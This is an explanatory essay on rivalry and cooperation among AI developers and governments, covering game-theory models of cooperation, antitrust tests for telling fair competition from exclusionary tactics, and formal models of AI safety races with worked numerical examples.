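# Competition and Cooperation Between AI Rivals: Telling Fair Rivalry from Harmful Tactics

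## How can rivals compete and cooperate at the same time?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and investment, and governments compete for the economic and military advantage that AI may bring. Both also face dangers that none of them can manage alone, so rivals sometimes work together. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, sell to many of the same customers. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. In the opening paragraph of its report, the company also said that its newest model, GPT-5, had improved substantially on several of the problems examined.

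A broader exchange was already running by then. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, reported that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, attempts to break into them, and dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the firms have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some rivals can also cooperate to compete with others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that extract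 results from their models.

Rivals can compete over one thing and cooperate on another at the same time. Competition is a contest for something the parties cannot all have, such as a customer's subscription or a military lead. Cooperation is coordinated action that leaves each party better off than it would be on its own. Collusion is cooperation in which competitors agree to stop competing on price, output, quality or territory, so customers pay more or get less. For example, two developers cooperate when they share information about jailbreaks, but agreeing on the price of a subscription would be collusion.

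### Co-opetition

The usual name for this mixture is co-opetition. A 1913 book on advertising used the word for oyster dealers who had orders to cooperate for the good of their supply network but still competed for customers in the same city. The word became common after 1996, when the business-school professors Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff published a book with that title. They objected to describing business as war. Nalebuff and Brandenburger (1997) point out in their article *Co‐opetition* that people expect a price war to have a victor, but in the end no one wins.

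Their central claim, which they restate in the strategy+business essay *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, is that creating value is cooperative and capturing it is competitive. For example, *The State*, a newspaper in Columbia, South Carolina, was losing readers to *USA Today* but took on the job of printing it on weekdays. *The State* needed 50% more printing capacity for its Sunday edition than for its weekday edition, so some of its presses stood idle most of the week, and *USA Today* had no weekend edition. The two papers continued to compete for readers and advertisers.

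How much each player gets depends on its added value, which Brandenburger and Nalebuff define as the total value all the players create with that player in the game, minus the total they would create without it. If competition is unrestricted, no player can get more than its added value. Suppose two companies can earn 10 units together on a joint project, while alone the first would earn 3 and the second 4. The first company's added value is 10 − 4 = 6, and the second's is 10 − 3 = 7. They can't both get their full added value, because that would take 13 units. The first company won't accept less than 3 and can't get more than 6. Both gain from the deal, but they compete over how to split the 3 extra units it creates.

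With more players, a company's added value depends heavily on how many substitutes it has. Glass adds enormous value to a laptop, which is useless without a screen. But several firms make the glass, and a computer maker could easily do without any one of them. The strategy+business essay puts a single glassmaker's added value at pennies per machine, or at dollars if its glass breaks less often than the others'. The essay also introduces the "complementor", a company whose products make yours more valuable. One company can be both a competitor and a complementor. For example, Google sells computing power to Anthropic and also sells Gemini, a rival to Claude.

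Companies work with competitors mostly for ordinary business reasons. In *The Rules of Co-opetition*, Brandenburger and Nalebuff list saving costs, taking on a project too big or too risky for one company, and trading skills. Their examples of rivals that have cooperated include Apple and Samsung, Ford and GM, and DHL and UPS.

Armstrong (1997), in *Review of Co-opetition by Adam M. Brandenburger and Barry J. Nalebuff*, recommended the book to his students but found most of its ideas old and its support thin. The book offers stories of companies that did well or badly, which can't show that a manager who followed its advice would have done better. Co-opetition is best treated as a vocabulary for describing how rivals can gain from cooperating. It leaves open whether they will keep their agreements. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two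 standard models for that question.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story in which police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Two frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can face the same kind of choice. Each is about to release a model and can either test it for safety for another month or skip the tests and release it now. If only one skips the tests, it wins customers. If both skip them, neither gains a lead and both risk an accident. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

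| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping, whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both skip and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had tested. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

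A promise alone does not help here, because even if A fully believes B's promise to test, A still gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. A penalty for breaking the promise would help. If each developer signs a contract and pays a fine of 2 for skipping, then skipping brings A 4 − 2 = 2 when B tests and 1 − 2 = −1 when B skips, so testing is now better in both cases. Any fine above 1 has this effect if an inspector catches every breach. If the inspector catches only one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4. This is why arguments about agreements between rivals so often turn into arguments about verification, meaning how one party can check that another is keeping its side.

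Repeated interaction can sometimes keep rivals to an agreement that no court enforces. Suppose the two developers face the same choice with each new model, and each will test until the other skips testing, then never test again. Let *w* be the probability that another round follows. If both always test, the expected payoff to each is 3/(1 − *w*). A developer that skips testing now can expect 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Testing is therefore at least as good whenever *w* is one third or more. The threat of retaliation doesn't work if one developer expects a single round to settle the contest, because there would be no later round in which to punish it. Several formal models of AI races address that possibility.

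With more than two parties, the dilemma becomes a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each member gains more by leaving the effort to the rest. For example, six companies could each contribute a piece of safety research that takes 3 units of value from the contributor and gives 1 to every company, including the contributor. If all six contribute, each ends up with 6 − 3 = 3. A company that holds back while the others contribute gets 5. Contributing always leaves a company 2 worse off than holding back, so nobody contributes and everyone gets nothing. One partial remedy is to exclude those who contribute nothing. The Frontier Model Forum restricted its exchange to member firms, which keeps outsiders from using the members' work. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can still take more than it gives.

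### The stag hunt

The other model comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *A Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. For example, a share of the stag might be worth 4 and a rabbit 3, while a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts a rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
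| **A hunts a rabbit** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B hunts the stag, A does best to join in, which earns A 4 instead of 3. But if B goes after a rabbit, A does best to do the same. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt rabbits. Both hunters do better with the stag, but they can get stuck hunting rabbits just because they doubt each other.

Here A needs only enough confidence in B, without any fine. If A puts the probability that B will hunt the stag at *p*, hunting the stag is worth 4*p* on average and the rabbit is worth a certain 3, so A should hunt the stag when *p* is above three quarters. If the rabbit were worth only 1, *p* would only need to be above one quarter. A can get that confidence from a promise, an inspection or B's past behavior. A promise helps because a hunter who expects the other to keep it does better by keeping it too.

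The two situations differ in what each party would do if it were certain that the other would cooperate. If the parties would still cheat, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need enforcement. If they would cooperate, they need reassurance, which much diplomacy is meant to provide.

People disagree about which game AI rivals are playing. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) argues that the United States and China are in something closer to a stag hunt, mainly because one country can use an AI model without leaving less of it for others. For example, anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases openly. The paper describes the prize for cooperating as partly commercial and partly the avoidance of shared mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other. It contrasts this with the film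 *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers race towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Game theorists call that contest chicken, and it differs from the prisoner's dilemma because the worst outcome for each driver comes when neither gives way.

That reason doesn't establish the conclusion. Which game the parties are in depends on how they rank the outcomes, and a government may well prefer being the only one with a powerful military system to any gain it could share, however easy the system is to copy. Babic and Wong's argument about mistakes is stronger, since it's hard to see what either government would gain from an accidental war.

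Armstrong argued in 1997 that real situations seldom match a game closely enough to predict what people will do. He cited his own experiments on eight conflicts, in which people who acted out the parts predicted the real outcome 63.6% of the time, compared with 18.2% for people who only thought the problem over. The people in the second group were not game theorists, so the experiments did not test game theory itself. They are still a good reason to use payoff tables to work out what an agreement would need, and to be wary of forecasts based on those tables.

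### What antitrust law forbids

Companies can often escape a prisoner's dilemma by signing an enforceable contract, but the law deliberately rules out some contracts between competitors. Firms that fix prices, for example, are in a prisoner's dilemma because each would gain by secretly undercutting the rest. Courts refuse to enforce their agreement, and prosecutors can charge them for making it. Customers benefit when the firms can't trust one another.

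Antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law, prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress competition. In the United States, the main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Cases under it mostly concern whether one firm gained or kept monopoly power by unfairly shutting out rivals, or whether rivals agreed not to compete. A firm doesn't break the law just by being large, or even by taking the whole market with a better product. An agreement not to compete can be illegal without a monopoly, so even two small firms can break the law by making one over the phone. European Union law has separate prohibitions that are much the same.

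American courts judge agreements between rivals in two main ways. Some agreements are per se illegal, which means a court condemns them without weighing their benefits. Price-fixing is the standard example, and others include bid-rigging and dividing up customers. Defendants cannot argue that their price was fair or their purpose good. Judges have seen enough of these agreements to conclude that they almost always do harm, so a long inquiry into each one would waste time.

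Most other agreements, usually including joint research, fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. The challenger must first show real harm in some market. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

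Sharing jailbreaks without discussing prices or release dates is far from running a cartel, which helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum kept its agreement narrow and had the member firms' lawyers help define its scope. It is less clear how the law would treat rivals that jointly slowed their work. That question became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

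### Companies and states

Courts can enforce agreements between rival companies. If one company breaks a lawful contract, the other can sue, and a judge can award damages and have officials collect them. A legislature can go further and require every developer in the country to run the same safety tests, so the rivals don't need an agreement to remove the advantage of skipping them.

States mostly have no such authority above them. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement measures in the United Nations Security Council. The European Union is a partial exception, since its court can fine member governments. But antitrust law does not stop two governments from agreeing to hold back. They may lawfully promise each other to build fewer missiles, but no one can make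 them keep the promise, so they have to rely on inspection, the threat of retaliation, or projects that both sides want to succeed.

Space exploration is an example of such a project, though cooperation came slowly. Brandenburger and Nalebuff recount that President Kennedy proposed a joint moon mission to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 and raised the idea again at the United Nations in 1963. The two countries raced to the moon instead. In 1975, still during the Cold War, an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. No court enforced that arrangement, but neither government had anything to gain from a failed docking.

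## What separates productive rivalry from harmful conduct?

In productive rivalry, parties try to win by improving what they offer or can do. An adversarial tactic gains an advantage by damaging, deceiving, stealing from or coercing a rival, or by shifting danger onto others. Harm to a rival doesn't by itself make conduct harmful, since a company may have to close after losing its customers to a better product.

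Designing a faster chip is clearly productive rivalry, and burning down a competitor's chip factory clearly is not, but a very low price or a campaign for stricter regulation could be either. Antitrust courts have had to sort such cases for more than a century, and lawyers and economists have proposed several tests for doing it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly* compares five of them. The department withdrew the report in May 2009, but the comparison is still a good guide to the arguments. The report also notes that all five tests have limited reach, because American antitrust law applies to what a company does on its own only if the company has monopoly power or is likely to get it.

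### A superior product or willful exclusion

The basic American distinction comes from the Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* Grinnell controlled three companies that monitored burglar and fire alarms from central stations. Together they had 87% of the national business accredited by insurers. Under the Court's opinion, a company monopolizes illegally if it has monopoly power and gained or kept that power willfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

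The alarm companies were easy to judge because their tactics didn't make anyone's alarm work better. They had divided up territories and bought 30 other alarm businesses. The largest of them, ADT, lowered its rates to meet competition and raised them in cities where it had none. It also threatened to retaliate against firms thinking of opening a station.

Most cases are harder, and the word "willful" doesn't help much. A company that spends ten years on a better product because it wants the whole market also acts willfully. The Department of Justice concluded that the wording gives little useful guidance. Later tests mostly replace the company's will with something a court can try to measure.

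### The no-economic-sense and equally efficient competitor tests

Werden (2006), an antitrust economist, supports a test under which conduct is exclusionary only if it would make no economic sense without its tendency to eliminate competition. Improving a chatbot passes because the better product brings in money even if every rival stays in business. Suppose a developer pays a data center's owner to turn a rival away, though the developer doesn't need the space. The payment fails the test because it makes sense only as a way to hurt the rival. One of the test's main attractions is that a company can apply it to its own plans before acting.

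The weakness of this test, as the Department of Justice pointed out, is that a move could pass even if it did tremendous harm to competition and earned only $1 apart from its effect on rivals. It can also be hard to tell how much of an expected profit comes from excluding rivals.

Under another test, the equally efficient competitor test, a move is suspect if it could drive out a rival as efficient as the company making it. Suppose a headset costs one company $20 to make and its rival $24, and both sell it for $26. The first company should be allowed to cut its price to $22, even if the rival fails. The department's report cites Judge Richard Posner, who thought it absurd to make an efficient firm hold a "price umbrella" over weaker ones.

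Critics reply that an inefficient rival can still protect customers. If the surviving company later charges $32, customers who saved $4 on each headset during the contest will then pay $6 more than they did before it. The test is also hard on young companies, which often need time and customers before they can match an established firm's costs. European courts have applied the test mainly to prices, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), the current official EU guidance on dominant companies. The Commission accepts that a less efficient competitor can sometimes keep a dominant company in check, for instance where entry is so difficult that an equally efficient one is unlikely to appear.

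### A worked example: pricing below cost

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to weaken rivals or drive them out. The tests can give different results for it from the same figures. Suppose a dominant company sells a chatbot subscription and has one rival. The company spends $6 a month on computing power for each subscriber, plus $30,000 a month in fixed costs. It now charges $11 a month and is considering two lower prices. The figures below are invented and assume that the rival stays in business.

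| Monthly price | Subscribers | Average variable cost | Average total cost | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | 3,000 | $6 | $16 | $15,000 |
| $9 | 6,000 | $6 | $11 | $12,000 |
| $5 | 10,000 | $6 | $9 | $40,000 |

Average variable cost includes only the costs that rise with each subscriber, here computing power. Average total cost also includes each subscriber's share of fixed costs.

Cutting the price to $9 reduces the company's loss by $3,000 a month even if the rival stays in the market, so the cut makes economic sense and passes Werden's test. The European Commission, by contrast, treats a dominant company's price as predatory if it is below average variable cost. If the price is above that but below average total cost, it is predatory only when it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition. The $9 price falls between the company's average variable cost of $6 and its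 average total cost of $11. If internal emails show that managers chose it to eliminate the rival, the company has broken the European rule, even though the cut would have made economic sense without the rival's exit.

A price of $5 doesn't even cover the cost of computing power. It leaves the company $25,000 a month worse off than a price of $11 would, which makes sense only if the rival leaves or shrinks. The price therefore fails Werden's test, and the Commission would treat it as predatory even without evidence of a plan.

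*Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard* (Salop, 2006) sets out the two-part rule that American courts apply, which comes from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision. The price must be below cost, and the company must be likely to recoup its losses later by charging more. Suppose the rival closes after a year, when the low price has cost the company an extra $300,000. The company then charges $16 and has 6,000 subscribers, because the rival's customers have nowhere else to go. It now makes a profit of $30,000 a month, which is $45,000 better than before the price war, so it recovers the $300,000 in just under seven months. But if a new competitor could enter after three months and push the price down again, the company would never recover the money, and the case against it would fail. In Europe it would lose either way, because the Commission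 doesn't have to show that recoupment was possible.

The American rule lets customers enjoy a low price when the company is unlikely to recoup its losses by charging them more later. The European rule lets a court act without predicting whether a new competitor will enter, and before the existing one fails. The two rules would differ less in a market that is slow and expensive to enter, such as the market for frontier AI models, because recoupment would be easier to prove there. The American result at $9 is less certain, since the Supreme Court left open which measure of cost to use.

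### Raising rivals' costs

A price test also misses cheap sabotage. Salop points out that a company could burn down a rival's factory and still pass a test based on price and cost, as long as it paid the arsonist little and kept its own price high. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gave this kind of strategy its usual name. It makes operating more expensive for competitors, whereas a price war takes away their revenue.

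*Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) turned the idea into a two-step test that requires harm to competition as well as to competitors. A court would first decide whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether those higher costs allow the company to raise its own price above the competitive level.

Krattenmaker and Salop's best example comes from their shorter article, *Exclusion and Antitrust*, which recounts an allegation that the aluminum producer Alcoa contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from rival aluminum makers. Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities. If the rivals could easily have gotten power elsewhere, the plan would have failed at the first step. If enough other aluminum makers had remained, or customers could have switched to steel, Alcoa couldn't have raised its price, and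 the plan would have failed at the second step.

This strategy is more dangerous than predatory pricing in several ways. It needn't cost the company much, and it can work even if no rival closes. It may also hurt customers immediately, because competitors with higher costs tend to raise their prices, whereas predatory pricing lowers prices at first.

The main objection is that many contracts that disadvantage a competitor also reduce the company's own costs. Liebeler, a law professor, complained that Krattenmaker and Salop would count those savings only in extreme cases, and only if they lowered prices directly. The disagreement is partly about whose gains matter. Krattenmaker and Salop imagine a practice that earns shareholders $1,000 and costs consumers $800. Society is $200 richer overall, but they see no reason for a law meant to protect consumers to allow it.

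The second step of their test also shows how much antitrust law leaves to other laws. If a company burns down the factory of one competitor among many, the others can produce more and prices may not rise. The fire would still be a crime, but it might not count as harm to competition under antitrust law. The same could be true of stealing a small company's trade secrets. A wider account of harmful conduct has to cover these wrongs even when no customer pays more.

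### Competition on the merits

European law comes closer to such an account. On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on unlawful exclusion of competitors by dominant companies and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). The guidelines centre on competition on the merits, which means competing through performance, such as lower prices, better quality and a wider choice of products. A dominant company generally breaks the law if its conduct departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company has already excluded anyone. The law still allows competition on the merits to drive less efficient companies out of business.

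The guidelines list three strong signs that a company has departed from fair competition: it misleads others, particularly public authorities; it misuses regulatory procedures or lawsuits to keep competitors out; or it breaks another law, such as a data protection rule, in a way that affects price, quality, choice or innovation. The Commission regards some conduct as harmful by nature, such as paying customers not to sell a competitor's product, or dismantling infrastructure that a competitor relies on, as Lithuania's national railway company did with a stretch of track.

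A dominant company can defend its conduct by showing that it was necessary for a legitimate aim, which can include product safety. The company has to provide evidence. Vague claims and its own commercial interests aren't enough, and it can't use the public interest as a pretext.

Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the guidelines leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. The criticism is fair, because "merits" is nearly as vague as "willful", and a company can't calculate in advance whether its conduct will depart from them. But the signs on the Commission's list are much more definite than the general idea. They are also easier to use outside antitrust law than a cost test, because we can tell whether a government has lied or abused a procedure without knowing any prices.

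### Five questions for companies and states

These tests were not designed for governments, which have no customers whose bills could be used to measure the harm. Prices are also a poor measure of safety, since a product can get cheaper while an accident becomes more likely. The five questions below keep the most useful parts of the law and add what it leaves out.

| Question | Where it comes from |
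|---|---|
| Does the actor gain by improving itself or by weakening its rival? | Antitrust law, which draws this distinction in *Grinnell* and refines it in the later tests |
| Does the move use deception, theft or coercion? | Partly antitrust law, which covers some deception and threats; theft comes from criminal and trade-secret law |
| Do outsiders bear the cost or the danger? | Antitrust law for costs to customers; danger to everyone else is an extension |
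| Would the actor accept the same move from its rival? | An extension, which none of the legal tests above includes |
| Can anyone undo the move? | An extension, though antitrust authorities do worry about lasting damage |

**Improving or weakening.** Many moves strengthen one rival and weaken another, such as hiring a competitor's best researcher. We can try to separate the two effects with Werden's test, by imagining that the competitor suffers no loss and checking whether the move is still worth making. Hiring a researcher usually is, unless the developer gives them nothing to do. The effects are harder to separate for states, because military strength matters mostly relative to that of other states. A state that arms only to defend itself can still frighten its neighbor, which scholars call the security dilemma.

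A move that uses **deception, theft or coercion** is adversarial, but that doesn't settle whether it is justified. States, for example, coerce one another openly, sometimes to enforce rules that most countries support. Deception and theft are fairly easy to recognize, but coercion has to be judged against a baseline. A threat is coercive when it would leave the other side worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other, or when it would take away something they have a right to. Refusing to sell something isn't coercion just because the other side badly wants it.

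**Outsiders.** Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that competition could push AI developers into a race to the bottom on safety, as in the prisoner's dilemma over testing. An accident could also harm people who never bought the products. Antitrust law addresses only part of this harm. The European Commission counts security and privacy protection as part of a product's quality, but its guidelines concern quality for the product's users, and bystanders are outside the market.

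One test is whether the actor would accept the same move from a rival, meaning that it would regard the move as within the rules. No company enjoys seeing a competitor cut its prices, but most would admit that the competitor has the right to do it. The test is useful because people judge their own side more kindly than the other. However, a strong party can readily accept a rule that only it can exploit. A state with the world's best hackers, for example, might be glad to let everyone hack. The actor therefore has to imagine swapping strength with its rival as well as roles. The Commission's guidelines support this, since a dominant company may have to give up practices that are lawful for smaller ones and cannot defend them by showing that small competitors do the same.

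People should require less evidence of harm before stopping a competitive move that can't be undone, though permanence alone doesn't make a move wrong. A company that cuts off a rival's access to a service can restore it the next day, so it is reasonable to wait for proof of harm. But once model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, have spread across the internet, the company can't take them back, and proof of harm may come too late to be of use.

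Good answers to some of the questions don't make up for bad answers to others. Theft is an adversarial tactic no matter how good the thief's own products are, and so is gaining an advantage by putting strangers in danger.

### Hard cases

Suppose a developer releases a better model at half the price, and a competitor loses its customers, goes bankrupt and lays off its staff. The damage is severe and probably permanent, but this is productive rivalry because the developer won by improving its own product, deceived nobody, and would have to accept the same treatment from the competitor. A better or cheaper product literally excludes other sellers, as *Weyerhaeuser and the Search for Antitrust's Holy Grail* (2007) observes, but forbidding it would be perverse.

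Suppose instead that the developer could halve its price only because it had stopped testing whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Customers would see the same cheap product, and the competitor would still go bankrupt. If no law required the safety tests and the price covered the developer's costs, the developer would pass the pricing tests. But it would have saved money by exposing everyone else to a greater risk, so its advantage would come at least partly from an adversarial tactic, whether or not the competitor survived.

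Friendly conduct between rivals can also harm customers. The *Grinnell* opinion describes an informal understanding between ADT and a competing alarm company in Washington, D.C., "that we would not solicit each other's accounts". ADT had also agreed in 1906 to divide services and territory with Holmes, which Grinnell later controlled along with ADT. They ended the agreement in 1947, but in 1961 Holmes was still operating only in its old areas. Neither company was trying to weaken the other, and each was glad to receive the same restraint it offered, but customers had fewer companies to choose from.

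When rivals collude against the public, asking whether a rival would accept the same move is useless, and their conduct has to be judged by the harm it does to outsiders. This would apply to two AI developers that privately agreed never to reveal each other's safety failures. An agreement to slow down development is harder to judge, because customers would wait longer for new products but the public might be safer.

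Campaigns for safety rules are even harder to judge. Pure exclusion is rare, according to Krattenmaker and Salop, and apart from Alcoa their examples mainly involve the misuse of government, such as petitioning an agency to keep a competitor out. Suppose a large developer lobbies for a law that requires $5 million of safety tests on every new model, which it can easily afford but a start-up can't. The law would raise rivals' costs and might let the developer charge more, but it might also prevent a disaster. The developer's motives are probably mixed, and it would be a mistake to reject a good rule because a company profits from it.

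It helps to ask whether the developer would still want the law if its competitors could comply cheaply. A legislator might propose a public laboratory that would run the same tests for small companies for free. The public would get the same protection, and the start-ups could stay in business. If the developer supports the laboratory, its concern about safety is easier to believe. If it opposes the laboratory without showing that the tests would be worse, it is probably trying to keep the start-ups out.

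## When does competition to build AI make everyone less safe?

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to go faster or take more risk because it expects the others to do so. Developers respond to this pressure when they skip safety tests to keep up with one another, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races. These models can help work out how rivals would respond to a given level of danger, and when they would hold back without anyone forcing them to. The models can't show how dangerous AI is, because the level of danger is an input.

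### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

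Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains *xse*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *x*, so its expected loss is *x*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, they choose total safety. The table shows the results for μ = 1.

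| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win by being careful, and so has less to lose by taking chances. Enmity between teams also raises the risk because it makes losing worse. When skill decides the race (a higher μ), the risk is lower because a team gains little by cutting corners.

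Surprisingly, information can make the race in the model more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks to catch up. If all the teams can see one another's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety until the rival no longer gains by undercutting it. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if every team knows all of them.

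Knowing a rival's capability can sometimes reduce the risk. When enmity and μ are both 0.4, two teams have an 81% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, but 67% if each also knows the other's. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows either capability. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

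In this model the teams choose once and can't react to one another, so nobody can reward restraint or punish recklessness. Some later models in which rivals can react to each other can give much more hopeful results.

### When two firms hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each develop AI at a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the level of AI that safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

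The hazard is the rate at which a disaster arrives. A constant hazard of 0.7, for example, means about a 50% chance of disaster within one unit of time. A firm that develops at full speed raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both firms' profits therefore grow at rate α − β if both race, and at *g*(α − β) if both develop at the speed of the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

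Their main result, Theorem 1, concerns Markov perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each firm's choice depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its strategy at any point. The theorem uses the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual risk. There are three cases:

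- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do firms that start level at the threshold pace forever.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer the race. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival never slows down. If the leader drops from full speed to *g*, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, avoiding it even temporarily is worth the lost growth.

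Suppose α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, the effective hazard is also λ. Pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4 to each firm, and racing together is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

| Hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | What the firms can settle on |
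|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | Either racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

At a hazard of 0.7 the firms are in something like a stag hunt, so reassurance could be enough to get them to pace.

At a hazard of 0.3, reassurance is useless because the firms prefer racing. Racing would still give them a 26% chance of disaster in each unit of time, and disaster would eventually be certain. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so a race that suits both firms could still be terrible for everyone else. They point out that firms that cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

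Faster safety progress also helps. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.3 could then settle on pacing, though this wouldn't be guaranteed, because racing would remain an equilibrium too. Safety research can therefore change how companies behave as well as make a given model less dangerous.

### Hidden progress

So far each firm can see what the other is doing. Real developers use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up has *L* units of time before its rival notices and starts racing too. It then keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* for as long as the race lasts.

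In the example with a hazard of 0.7, each firm gets 0.4 by pacing. The value of cheating is

(1 − exp(−2.2*L*))/2.2 + exp(−2.2*L*)/2.7.

The first part comes from the period before the rival notices, and the second from the race that follows. The numbers 2.2 and 2.7 combine discounting, the hazard and the growth of profits in each period. With a detection lag of 0.1, cheating is worth 0.387 and the firms keep pacing. With a lag of 0.3, it is worth 0.411 and each firm would rather cheat. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.20, so the firms keep pacing only if they detect cheating sooner than that.

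The limit of 0.20 is in the model's units of time, so its calendar length depends on how heavily firms discount future profits. If one unit is a year, the limit is about ten weeks, but *r* = 3 then describes extremely impatient firms, which value profits a year away at only 5% of today's. If firms discount by a more ordinary 10% a year, one unit is 30 years and the limit is about six years. The limit also rises steeply with the hazard, from about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.61 at 0.9. Pacing survives any lag when the hazard is above 1.0, but doesn't survive even a very short lag when it is below 0.5.

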